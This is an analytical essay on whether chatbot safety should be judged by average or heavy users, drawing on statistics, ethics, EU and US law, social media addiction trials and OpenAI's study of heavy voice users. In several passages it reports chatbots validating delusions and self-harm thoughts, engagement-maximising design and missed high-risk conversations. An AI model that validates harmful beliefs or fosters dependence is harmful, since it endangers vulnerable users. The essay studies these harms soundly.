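# Judging Conversational AI Safety by Its Heaviest Users

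## What it means to judge a chatbot by its heaviest users

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, at 900 million. People ask chatbots for recipes, computer code and tax advice, and some talk to them for company. Anyone judging whether a chatbot is safe has to decide whose outcomes count, for example those of the average user or those of the people who use it most.

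### Two users and two standards

Ruth and Daniel are two invented users of the same chatbot. Ruth asks it for a recipe twice a week and spends three minutes on it each time. Daniel talks to it for four hours every night. Ruth's week comes to six minutes and Daniel's to 28 hours, so Daniel accounts for as much conversation as 280 people like Ruth. If the chatbot saves Ruth a little trouble but, over some months, causes Daniel to sleep less and stop seeing friends, is it safe?

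Under the average-user standard, a chatbot is safe enough if the mean outcome across all users is acceptable. Each user counts equally, so one Daniel among 280 Ruths barely changes the mean. The heavy-user standard requires acceptable outcomes among heavy and dependent users, so convenience for any number of Ruths cannot make up for a bad outcome for Daniel.

The first rule uses "if" because a good mean is enough for a pass under the average-user standard. The second uses "only if" because good outcomes for people like Daniel are necessary under the heavy-user standard but may not be enough. A developer could still fail the chatbot because it gave Ruth a home-canning recipe that causes botulism. Neither rule defines "acceptable" or sets a baseline for it. Daniel may have slept badly for years, so the fair comparison is with Daniel's life over the same months without the chatbot, which nobody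 can observe.

The word "average" can also mislead, because it can describe users or minutes of conversation. In a population of 280 Ruths and one Daniel, a randomly chosen user will almost always be a Ruth, but a randomly chosen minute of conversation will be Daniel's half the time. Researchers can truthfully report either average. The average-user standard uses the first, counting each person once.

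Much existing safety testing uses the average user as its yardstick by default. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the safety of chatbot advice on health and money, once for a generic user and once with a description of a particular person. They argue that scoring without the description implicitly assumes an "average user" and so hides how much the risk varies between people.

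The question in its present form dates from March 2025, when OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two joint studies of affective use, meaning conversation with emotional content, such as seeking comfort or expressing affection. One study analyzed ChatGPT conversations, and the other was a trial with volunteers. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), warned that because such use is concentrated in a small group, its impact "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". The full paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), urged researchers to study "specific user populations instead of just aggregate platform behavior", particularly people whose use is far above average.

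The advice to study a chatbot's heaviest users does not imply that the chatbot must pass or fail on what researchers find there. One can agree that platform-wide averages miss things and still hold that small gains to hundreds of millions of people should weigh against serious losses to a few. The heavy-user standard adds a judgement about what a developer owes those few people, and that judgement needs its own defence.

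### Heavy, dependent and vulnerable users

Daniel's four hours a night with the chatbot show that he uses it a great deal, but not that he cannot stop or that he was fragile to begin with. People often conflate these three descriptions when they discuss users like him.

A heavy user is someone near the top of the distribution of use, whether or not that use is harmful. The measure, such as minutes or messages, has to be stated because researchers draw the line in very different places. For part of its work, OpenAI counted as heavy the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on a given day. Morrin and colleagues, who analysed reports of mental health harm, recorded "intensive use" when someone used a chatbot for most of their waking hours, or in repeated sessions that lasted eight hours or more or ran through the night. Daniel, at four hours, doesn't meet the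 second definition, and if he types he can't meet the first. If everybody halved their use tomorrow, there would still be 1,000 heaviest voice users, but there might be nobody left above a threshold set in hours.

A dependent user is someone who finds it hard to control their use of a chatbot or is distressed without it, in a way that harms other parts of their life. The idea comes from addiction research, and questionnaires based on that research measure what researchers call problematic use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) lists the features these questionnaires cover, including preoccupation, discomfort when the product is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, and loss of interest in other things. Suh and colleagues also warn against inferring problematic use from time spent using a chatbot, since heavy use "may remain purposeful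 and controlled".

"Dependence" also has a narrower sense. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses "emotional dependence" to mean a pattern of intense need and craving, submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. A person could be unable to stop using a chatbot at work without that emotional attachment, so it helps to check which kind of dependence a study measured.

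A vulnerable user is at higher risk for reasons that predate their use of the chatbot, such as illness, isolation or youth. Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and told them to consider money troubles, lack of social support, chronic illness and poor access to resources such as technical know-how. None of these factors concerns the chatbot, and the highly vulnerable clients had several at once.

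Each group has members who belong to neither of the others:

- A translator works with a chatbot open for seven hours a day, shuts the laptop at six and goes on holiday for a fortnight without missing it. She is in good health and has plenty of company. She is a heavy user only.
- An office worker cannot send a message to his wife or his manager without first asking a chatbot whether the tone is right. It takes him ten minutes a day in all. He has tried to give it up and failed, he panics when the service is down, and his work is late because of it. He had no particular troubles before. He is a dependent user only.
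- A woman with bipolar disorder asks a chatbot one question in three months: whether she can stop taking her lithium now that she feels well. She is a vulnerable user only, and a single bad answer could put her in hospital.

Counting minutes would also miss the office worker, though counting how often he opens the chatbot might identify him. No measure of use would identify the woman on lithium. The heavy-user standard, as defined here, covers heavy and dependent users, so it protects vulnerable people only if they are also heavy or dependent users. Someone worried mainly about the lithium question needs a different test, perhaps of the kind Kempermann and colleagues tried.

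These groups overlap in practice, which is why people confuse them. Bengio and colleagues raise the concern that people with existing mental health problems may both use AI more and be more susceptible to having their symptoms amplified. If so, distress among heavy users has three possible explanations: the hours of use, the loss of control over it, or earlier mental health problems. The first step in telling these apart is to record them separately. Morrin and colleagues did this, with separate entries for intensive use, compulsive use (impaired control, plus either putting the chatbot before other activities or continuing despite recognised harm) and earlier psychiatric diagnoses. However, their form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses.

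### How an average of zero can contain harm

The case against relying on the mean is arithmetic, and it uses the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores in a group are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average and about 95% within two. Researchers use the SD to compare effects across questionnaires with different scales. On a well-being scale with an average of 50 and an SD of 10, a gain of 0.05 SD is half a point, and a loss of 0.95 SD is nine and a half points. A person who started in the middle of the group would score higher than about 52% of it after the gain, but only about 17% after the loss.

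Now suppose that a chatbot gives 95% of its users the gain and 5% the loss. The mean effect is

0.95 × (+0.05) + 0.05 × (−0.95) = 0.0475 − 0.0475 = 0.

Judged by this figure alone, the chatbot would meet the average-user standard even though one user in twenty is much worse off. For a product with 900 million users, that is 45 million people.

| Who changes | Effect on them | Effect on everyone else | Mean effect |
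|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of users | −0.95 SD | +0.05 SD | 0 |
| 1% of users | −0.95 SD | +0.05 SD | +0.04 SD |
| 5% of users | +0.95 SD | −0.05 SD | 0 |

The rarer a serious harm is, the less likely the mean is to show it. In the third row, the harmed group shrinks to 1% while each harmed person's loss stays the same, and the mean becomes positive. To bring the mean back to zero, each person in that 1% would have to lose 4.95 SD, which is far outside the range of ordinary scores.

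The last row reverses the example, so the small group benefits and everyone else is slightly worse off. A tester who looked only at the small group would rate this chatbot highly.

Medical researchers have long known that an average can hide differences between patients. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* (Giles, Foulon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally large groups of patients who respond to a treatment in opposite ways. The average effect tends towards zero, however large the study and however good its data. *Understanding heterogeneity of treatment effect in critical care trials* (Tirupakuzhi Vijayaraghavan, Besen and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that looks good on average because it helps a few patients greatly, while doing nothing for the rest or harming them.

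None of this shows that the people made worse off are the heaviest users. In the second row of the table, they could be people like the woman on lithium, spread across light and heavy users. The average among the heaviest 5% of users would then also be about zero, and the chatbot would pass a test that compared group averages under either standard. Judging by heavy users catches hidden harm only if harm and heavy use are correlated, which is an empirical question.

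### Reading the evidence

To compare light and heavy users, researchers often rank people by use and divide the ranking into ten equal parts, called deciles. Among 1,000 users, the top decile is the 100 who use the product most. Use can vary widely within that group, which can include both Daniel and somebody who chats for half an hour a day.

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to get the product or go without it, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. Without random assignment, a third factor can produce a misleading link. NIHR Evidence's *Glossary* gives the example that people who carry a lighter are more likely to develop lung cancer, but smoking is the cause. Loneliness could be such a factor here if it leads people both to talk to chatbots at night and to feel worse.

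A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how precise the estimate is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the usual "95%" describes the method. If researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of them would contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that a particular calculated interval contains it.

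Suppose 1,000 existing users of the chatbot with the zero average effect join a trial in which half keep using it and half give it up. Suppose also that records of earlier use identify the 5% whom the chatbot harms, 25 in each half, and that the estimates exactly match the true values. The interval for the average effect runs from about −0.12 to +0.12 SD, which looks reassuring, but the interval for the harmed group runs from about −1.5 to −0.4 SD, which clearly shows harm. If the harmed group were only 1% of users, the trial would compare five people with five. The interval would then extend more than one SD either side of the estimate and include zero, even though each of those people was harmed just as much.

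When the range for a difference includes zero, there may still be a real difference, because random variation in a small study can hide even a large effect. This matters for heavy users, who are nearly always a small part of a study. NIHR Evidence tells readers that with such a range "we can conclude there is no difference", but Greenland and colleagues rightly list that inference among the common mistakes.

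A moderator is a characteristic of users that changes the size of an effect. Possible moderators include age, isolation, and the amount of use before a trial began. Researchers look for moderators to find out whether an average conceals opposite effects, but it is easy to test too many. Comparing ten deciles on four outcomes takes forty tests, and at the usual 5% error rate, about two will look like real effects when there are none. Tirupakuzhi Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recall the best-known warning, a heart-attack trial whose investigators broke down the effect of aspirin by patients' star signs. Researchers who suspect harm among heavy users should therefore state that suspicion and define heavy use before seeing the results.

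Finally, the dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes as exposure rises, here from Ruth's six minutes a week to Daniel's 28 hours. Its shape affects which standard to choose. If every extra hour did the same small amount of harm to anyone, the curve would be a straight line, and the mean harm would depend only on the mean number of hours. If there were no harm below two hours a day and a great deal above, we could learn very little about Daniel from the mean. The curve is hard to draw because researchers can randomly assign whether Daniel has a chatbot, but he decides how long to talk to it, and whatever keeps him up for four hours may also be making him unhappy.

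## Choosing whose outcomes set the standard

Suppose researchers found that the chatbot made Daniel lose sleep and friends. The developer would still have to decide whether that is enough to fail a product that slightly benefits Ruth and hundreds of millions of people like her. People who say it is argue mainly that harm falls mostly on those with the most exposure, and that some harms are too serious to be offset by other people's small gains. They also make arguments about the number of users, the future and companies' motives.

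### Arguments for a heavy-user standard

Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) associates delusions, emotional dependence and suicide with chatbot use, "especially sustained, longer-term engagement". It also reports that US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law. The link with long use is plausible because a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, so a false belief that goes unchallenged in the first hour can affect every reply in the fourth. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for risk that builds up over time and appears in "subtle or evolving cues". Ruth's three-minute exchanges give these problems little time to develop.

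The known cases are not a random sample. Reporters and lawyers find people who left behind months of transcripts, while a single bad answer about lithium may leave no trace that anyone connects with a chatbot. Light users are also so numerous that they could account for most of the cases even if each ran little risk, a pattern epidemiologists call the prevention paradox. A defender of the heavy-user standard can accept this, because the standard concerns how much risk each person bears, and Daniel's could be many times Ruth's whichever group has most of the cases. The selection problem is harder to answer, because heavy users are the right people to focus on only if risk rises with use or dependence.

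The death of 16-year-old Adam Raine prompted the claim about grave harm. His parents sued in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm and so led to his suicide. BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025), a blog post on medical ethics, quotes a demand that OpenAI make the model involved, GPT-4o, safe or "pull GPT-4o from the market today". The demand doesn't mention how many people found GPT-4o useful, presumably because whoever made it thinks the number doesn't matter.

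The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended that kind of thinking in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that we should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

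Road traffic is a difficult case for this view. Every country permits speeds that will certainly kill some people so that others can arrive sooner, and few of us think this is seriously wrong. One difference is that most drivers share both the risk and the convenience, so each can reasonably accept the trade-off for their own sake. With a chatbot that harms mainly its heaviest users, Ruth would get the convenience while Daniel carried the risk. The road example is therefore a somewhat weaker objection, but only if the harm does fall on a distinct group.

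Scanlon's example also has pain on one side and only entertainment on the other, whereas a chatbot may both cause and prevent grave harms. If it talks some people out of suicide, their lives count as much as the lives lost because of it. So under the claim about grave harms, helping any number of people with recipes can't make up for Adam Raine's death, but a tester still has to count the deaths that the chatbot prevents.

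The number of users comes into the argument because a tiny percentage of a very large population is a lot of people. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, along with the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply 560,000 people a week. But many of them might have had the same crisis without a chatbot, and scale multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. A chatbot with eight million weekly users and the same rate would have 5,600 such people a week, and each of them would matter just as much.

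Scale does affect what a developer can reasonably be expected to do. Engineers build a safeguard once, and it costs about the same whether it protects 5,600 people or 560,000, so the largest companies have the weakest excuse for ignoring a rare harm. This is a good reason to spend money on small groups of users, but not much of a reason to fail a chatbot if some harm remains after the money has been well spent.

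Some people see today's heavy users as an early warning. The Virginia report cites a 2026 Pew survey in which around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. If people also start spending more time on them, Daniel's habits may become common, and the time to learn about the consequences is now. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

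However, what happened to Daniel may not predict what would happen to Ruth at four hours a night. He chose those hours when few others did, possibly for reasons Ruth will never share. The products also change. According to the BMJ post, OpenAI reported that its later model GPT-5.2 gave between 39% and 52% fewer "undesired responses", so some of the evidence from GPT-4o's heaviest users may already be out of date. Using heavy users to predict what will happen to others therefore seems the weakest argument for the standard. It justifies watching heavy users closely, but hardly justifies failing a product for harm that its ordinary users may never experience.

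The argument from motive starts with what companies gain from long conversations. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), a clinician, Dr Whiteside, says that developers design chatbots to keep people engaged, since "more time means more free data for companies". A speaker at a May event held by Brookings (2026), a think tank in Washington, said that a company that designs more safely on its own loses market share. Raicu quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A good platform-wide average is an obvious example of what they would be inclined to publish.

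The record is more mixed than this suggests. OpenAI itself published both the warning that averages could hide the effects of affective use and the 0.07% estimate. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee also costs more to serve the longer they talk, so Daniel may be unprofitable. And a company could flatter itself under a heavy-user standard too, by defining "heavy" so broadly that the translator and thousands like her dilute the bad outcomes. If companies' motives are the concern, somebody else should do the measuring. Partnership on AI's *When a chatbot becomes your therapist* says that companies' internal validation cannot replace independent evaluation.

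### Arguments against it

Some of the heaviest users may be the people a chatbot helps most. A woman who has lost the use of her hands might keep one running all day to write her letters and order her shopping. A housebound man might have nobody else to talk to after his carer leaves. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a survey suggesting that, among people who say they have a mental disorder, almost half have consulted a chatbot, often alongside ordinary therapy. The article says there is only thin evidence that chatbots help with mental illness, so nobody yet knows how large these benefits are.

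A heavy-user standard, properly applied, would count such benefits because it is based on how heavy users fare, not on how much time they spend. The objection does apply to crude versions, such as a rule that failed any chatbot with too many four-hour users. It also exposes a problem with averaging outcomes across heavy users. Suppose that out of 100 heavy users, 80 gain 0.3 SD in well-being and 20 lose 0.9 SD. The group gains 0.06 SD on average, so the chatbot passes even though a fifth of its heavy users are much worse off. An average for heavy users can hide harm to some of them, just as an average for all users can hide harm to heavy users, unless the tester looks separately at those who are dependent or getting worse.

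Another consideration is what these people would have instead. MindSite News reports on a check of a chatbot's safeguards that found three missed cases of possible high risk in 800 conversations, or 0.38%. It points out that human care also fails, since about half of people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder at the time, and most deny suicidal intent when a clinician asks. The comparison is a fair warning against demanding perfection, but the failure rate depends on which conversations are counted. MindSite News places the three misses in a group of 80 conversations and says the chatbot responded satisfactorily in the other 77. Among those 80, the failure rate is 3.75%, ten times as high. Someone worried about people at risk would quote this higher rate instead of the 0.38% that fits an average-user standard.

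The objection from autonomy is that adults may decide for themselves how to spend their time. John Stuart Mill stated the principle in *On Liberty* (1859): "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, applies it to chatbots in *The case for treating adults as adults*, a response to lawsuits by adults who say that long conversations with ChatGPT brought on delusions and emotional trauma. FIRE argues that if the suits succeed, developers will have to remove anything that could trigger their most vulnerable users and treat every capable adult "as if they are on suicide watch".

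FIRE supports this with the example of Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama *War of the Worlds*. Hundreds of people complained to the US broadcasting regulator, which took no formal action, and the predicted damage never came. But in other cases, such as tobacco, the early alarm was justified. Unlike a conversational AI, Welles's broadcast also ended the same evening and could not reply to a frightened listener.

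The principle is a serious obstacle to restricting use merely because it is heavy. The translator works with a chatbot for seven hours a day because it suits her, and nobody has the right to stop her. The principle is less of an obstacle when a user is dependent. The office worker has tried to give up his chatbot and failed, so a design that makes giving up harder does not serve his sovereignty. Mill allowed that an official could seize a man about to step onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe, since the man "does not desire to fall into the river". Many dependent users fall between the translator and the man at the bridge, because they know the risk and use the chatbot most nights anyway.

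Others defend paternalism outright. Columbia Political Review's *You're Absolutely Right* supports passing conversations that contain suicidal thoughts to human staff, and compares this to doctors' duty to operate on people who arrive unconscious after a suicide attempt. The comparison is persuasive for emergencies, but it doesn't help with Daniel, who is losing sleep and is in no immediate danger.

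FIRE argues that a chatbot's output is speech, and that US courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of what they say. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed a lawsuit to proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the companion app Character.AI, and declined at that stage to hold that the app's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so the question remains open. Either way, free-speech law limits what the state may impose. A developer that voluntarily adopts a heavy-user standard may annoy its customers, but it doesn't restrict anyone's constitutional rights.

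Safeguards can annoy users who don't need them. If a chatbot showed all 800 million users a ten-second warning once a week, they would spend about 2.2 million hours a week reading it, and nearly all of that time would be wasted. A chatbot that avoids every dark subject is also less useful to novelists, nurses and the bereaved. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* treats the Raine case as a sign of a growing concern but says that such tragedies are "not the norm", and a developer may ask why typical users should accept a worse product. How much worse it has to be for them depends on how well the developer can target its safeguards. The updates that OpenAI described in May 2026 respond to signs of risk in a particular conversation, so they should not affect Ruth's recipes. The break reminders that some laws require are less targeted and reach everyone who talks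 for long enough.

Daniel may talk to the chatbot so much because he was already lonely, and it may have done nothing to him. Neither standard would count that loneliness against the chatbot. A tester who only compared heavy users with light ones would then fail a harmless chatbot, and might take company away from people who had little of it. But even if Daniel was lonely before, the chatbot could have made him lonelier, and if many of the heaviest users are lonely, any harmful tendency it has will reach the people with the least support.

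Another objection is that a concern with extreme cases is too narrow. The Hemingway Report's *All the harm we cannot see* tells the story of Marcus, a chatbot user who never has a crisis but slowly changes. It suggests that chatbots could be altering how people handle difficult emotions, or how they build or avoid intimacy. If such changes were small and affected nearly everyone, a test confined to heavy and dependent users could miss them, and finding them would require a good study of the average across all users. The heavy-user standard allows such a study, but a developer would be wrong to pass a chatbot on the outcomes of its heavy users alone.

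### The ethics behind the choice

These disagreements follow from older ones about how to add up good and harm. In the utilitarian tradition, what matters is total welfare, and Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". For a fixed number of people, raising the total also raises the mean, so this tradition is the natural basis for an average-user standard. Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), set out the view that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Harry Frankfurt, in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), held that the important thing is for everyone to have enough, which implies a minimum that no group may fall below. The chatbot in the earlier example lowers well-being by 0.95 SD for 1% of its users and raises it by 0.05 SD for everyone else. Averaged over all users, the gains are 0.99 × 0.05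 = 0.0495 SD and the losses are 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 SD, so it passes on total welfare. If losses to the worse off count for more, it fails once a unit of loss weighs more than 0.0495 ÷ 0.0095, or about 5.2, times as much as a unit of gain. Under a minimum, it fails if the loss leaves that 1% below the line, however much others gain. The heavy-user standard is closest to a minimum, applied to people whom the tester selects by their use. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would first want to know whether heavy users are badly off, since some, like the translator, are not.

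### Average and vulnerable consumers in law

For two decades, European consumer law has had to choose whether to judge commercial practices by their effect on the average person or on the more exposed one. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort, or are likely to distort, people's economic decisions. Article 5(2) ordinarily assesses that distortion by the effect on the "average consumer", whom the directive's preamble describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In November 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the European Court of Justice qualified this description by accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's judgement.

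Article 5(3) sets a different standard for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of "a clearly identifiable group of consumers who are particularly vulnerable" because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this effect, a court judges the practice from the viewpoint of the average member of that group. For example, a companion app might answer every goodbye with a plea to stay. Even if the average consumer would ignore the plea, a court could ask how it affects the average isolated elderly person, provided the developer could foresee that it would keep such people paying for a subscription.

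The article fits heavy users imperfectly because it defines its groups by vulnerability and does not mention heavy use. The European Commission's 2021 guidance narrows this gap by treating the article's list of causes as incomplete and accepting that vulnerability can depend on circumstances. It also suggests that when a trader closely personalises a practice, the standard can be the individual it targets. A chatbot that adapts to each user might qualify. Otherwise the law still averages within the group, which brings back the problem of the 80 heavy users who gain and the 20 who lose. The directive also covers economic decisions rather than health, although the guidance counts a decision to keep using a service as an economic decision.

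Product liability law addresses safety more directly, but it also starts from a general expectation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", and the preamble ties this to the public at large. But courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group the product is intended for. Using a chatbot for four hours a night is now foreseeable. The directive also counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as injury, so an injured user need not show physical harm.

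US law on allergic reactions to products is relevant to the argument about numbers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of case law that US judges often follow, a seller must warn of a hidden ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. The more severe the reaction, the smaller that number can be. Severity and numbers therefore trade off, as they do in a standard based on average outcomes but not in one that sets an absolute minimum. However, the rule requires only a warning, which helps little if a user already knows he can't stop.

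### The trials over addictive design

In 2026, US juries considered whether social media companies were liable for designs that kept young people hooked. In the first case in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, Kaley G.M., said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what other people post. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers therefore focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

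Part of the companies' defense was that their platforms are safe for most young users, according to Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case*. This is an even weaker claim than a good average, since a product can be safe for most people and harm the rest so badly that the average is bad. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one juror as saying of the companies, "We wanted them to realize this was unacceptable."

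The jury had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. Nobody asked it to weigh that harm against the benefits to all other users, so it would be a stretch to say that it adopted a heavy-user standard. Kaley was a child and, by her own account, addicted, so we cannot infer from the verdict how jurors would treat an adult who used a product heavily. If the verdict stands, it establishes that being safe for most people is not a complete defence. Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta filed notice of appeal in July. YouTube said it would appeal too.

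No second Los Angeles jury has ruled on the point. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny* reports that Meta paid him nothing, and that legal observers warned against reading much into either result. Another trial was due to open on 4 November. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled during jury selection, and its *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported the end of the case the following Monday. Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

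State governments have won far larger sums. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harms to children, and AFP's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) puts the eventual combined penalty at $942 million. In August, a group of states went to trial in Oakland. Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens* reports that they accused Meta of hiding what it knew and putting profits before safety, and that Meta replied that its safety practices were among the best in the industry. Meta settled about a week later. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal covered claims by 47 states and committed Meta to new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. AFP puts the settlement at more than $18 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over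 Social Media Harms* says a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, presumably those in the case before her.

The promised changes protect teenagers, whom a company can identify by age. They do nothing for an adult who scrolls until three in the morning, and if chatbot law follows the same course, it won't protect Daniel either.

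## Measuring how use and distress are spread across users

To judge a chatbot by what happens to people like Daniel, a developer first needs someone to find them in the company's records. Whether Daniel counts as a heavy user depends on what the researcher measures, over what period, and whether the records identify the person using each account.

### Choosing what to count

Minutes of use come closest to what most people mean by heavy use, but only spoken conversations have a recorded length. Records of typed conversations show when each message arrived, but not how long the user spent reading and writing. Phang and colleagues needed minutes for both kinds of conversation in their trial with volunteers, so they estimated the time spent on typed ones. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap as use. Otherwise, they counted 15 seconds for the message. For someone who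 typed one long message every two minutes for four hours, the estimate would be well under an hour. When they checked this method against voice recordings, its estimates tended to be too low.

Messages are easier to count, but ranking users by messages places voice users too high, because someone talking aloud asks one short question at a time, while someone typing may put six into a single message. Counting days of use would rank the translator, with her seven hours a day, the same as a colleague who asks one question each morning. The share of a person's conversations that are emotional doesn't measure the amount of emotional use, so someone who opened a chatbot only once, to talk about a funeral, would score 100%.

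The shorter the period, the more a ranking of users reflects unusual days. A student cramming for an exam may be among Tuesday's heaviest users and hardly appear again all month. Weekly figures also leave out anyone who didn't use the chatbot that week. Someone who uses it one week in four appears in only a quarter of the weekly counts, so "weekly users" as a group use the chatbot somewhat more often than account holders overall.

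The account at the top of a ranking may be run by a program. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of public chat logs, reports huge jumps in the numbers of conversations and users after September 2024, which coincided with a surge of templated messages like those programs send. Removing the templated conversations shrank the jumps by more than half, but the researchers still found the remaining numbers anomalous and left the later data out of their main analysis. A script that sends a message every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, which would rank it above Daniel. Shared and duplicate accounts cause smaller errors. For example, a family on one subscription can look like one heavy user.

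### Sampling users or messages

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in a given week, and they send 1,000 messages between them.

| Users | Messages each | Total messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 360 | 36% |
| 9 | 40 | 360 | 36% |
| 1 | 280 | 280 | 28% |

The mean is 10 messages per user, although nobody sends exactly 10. The median, the number sent by the middle user when all users are ranked by message count, is 4. The top 1% of users send 28% of the messages, and the top 10% send 64%.

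Ten messages drawn at random have a 96% chance of including at least one from the heaviest user, but ten users drawn at random have only a 10% chance of including that person. A researcher who samples ten users will usually conclude that nobody sends more than 40 messages. Users send 10 messages on average, but the sender of a randomly drawn message sends an average of 94. To study heavy users, researchers can rank everyone by message count, sample extra people from the top, and give each of those people less weight when calculating figures for the whole population.

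The choice between counting messages and counting users matters just as much for distress. If the heaviest user expresses distress in half of their messages and nobody else does, 14% of messages contain distress but only 1% of users express it. If 14 of the light users each send one distressed message instead, 1.4% of messages contain distress but 14% of users express it. A company that wanted to look good could report the share of users in the first case and the share of messages in the second.

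Most of what we know about ordinary ChatGPT use comes from counting messages. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. Gizmodo, citing the same research, reported that about 2% of messages came from people using ChatGPT as a therapist or friend, and that "0.4% of people" discussed relationships and personal reflections. The 0.4% figure is a mistake. In the paper, relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play account for 0.4%.

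Two per cent of messages could come from many users or very few. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives totals for mid-2025 of 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users, a mean of 25 messages per user per week. Two per cent of the weekly total is 350 million messages. Half of all users might have sent one each, which would be of little concern. Or 0.2% of users might have sent 250 each, which would mean there were 1.4 million people like Daniel.

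Online forums give yet another picture of AI use. A post on forklightning, the newsletter of the study's co-author David Deming, discusses a Harvard Business Review article that ranked "Therapy and Companionship" as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on forums such as Reddit and Quora, where few people post about using AI for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe.

### OpenAI's study of its heaviest voice users

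Phang and colleagues oversampled the heaviest users. In late 2024 they assembled two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages sent on any day joined the "power user" group and stayed in it for the rest of the study, however little they talked afterwards. The control group was a random sample of voice users. Over 90 days, this rule could produce a group of anywhere from 1,000 people, if the same ones ranked in the top 1,000 every day, to 90,000, if nobody did so twice. The power users therefore included some people who used voice heavily on a regular basis and others who did so on only one day.

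To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. A language model answered set questions about each transcript, which the researchers call classifiers. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If the answer to a relevant broad question was yes, the model also answered some of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot had called the user "sweetie". The platform study produced about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations.

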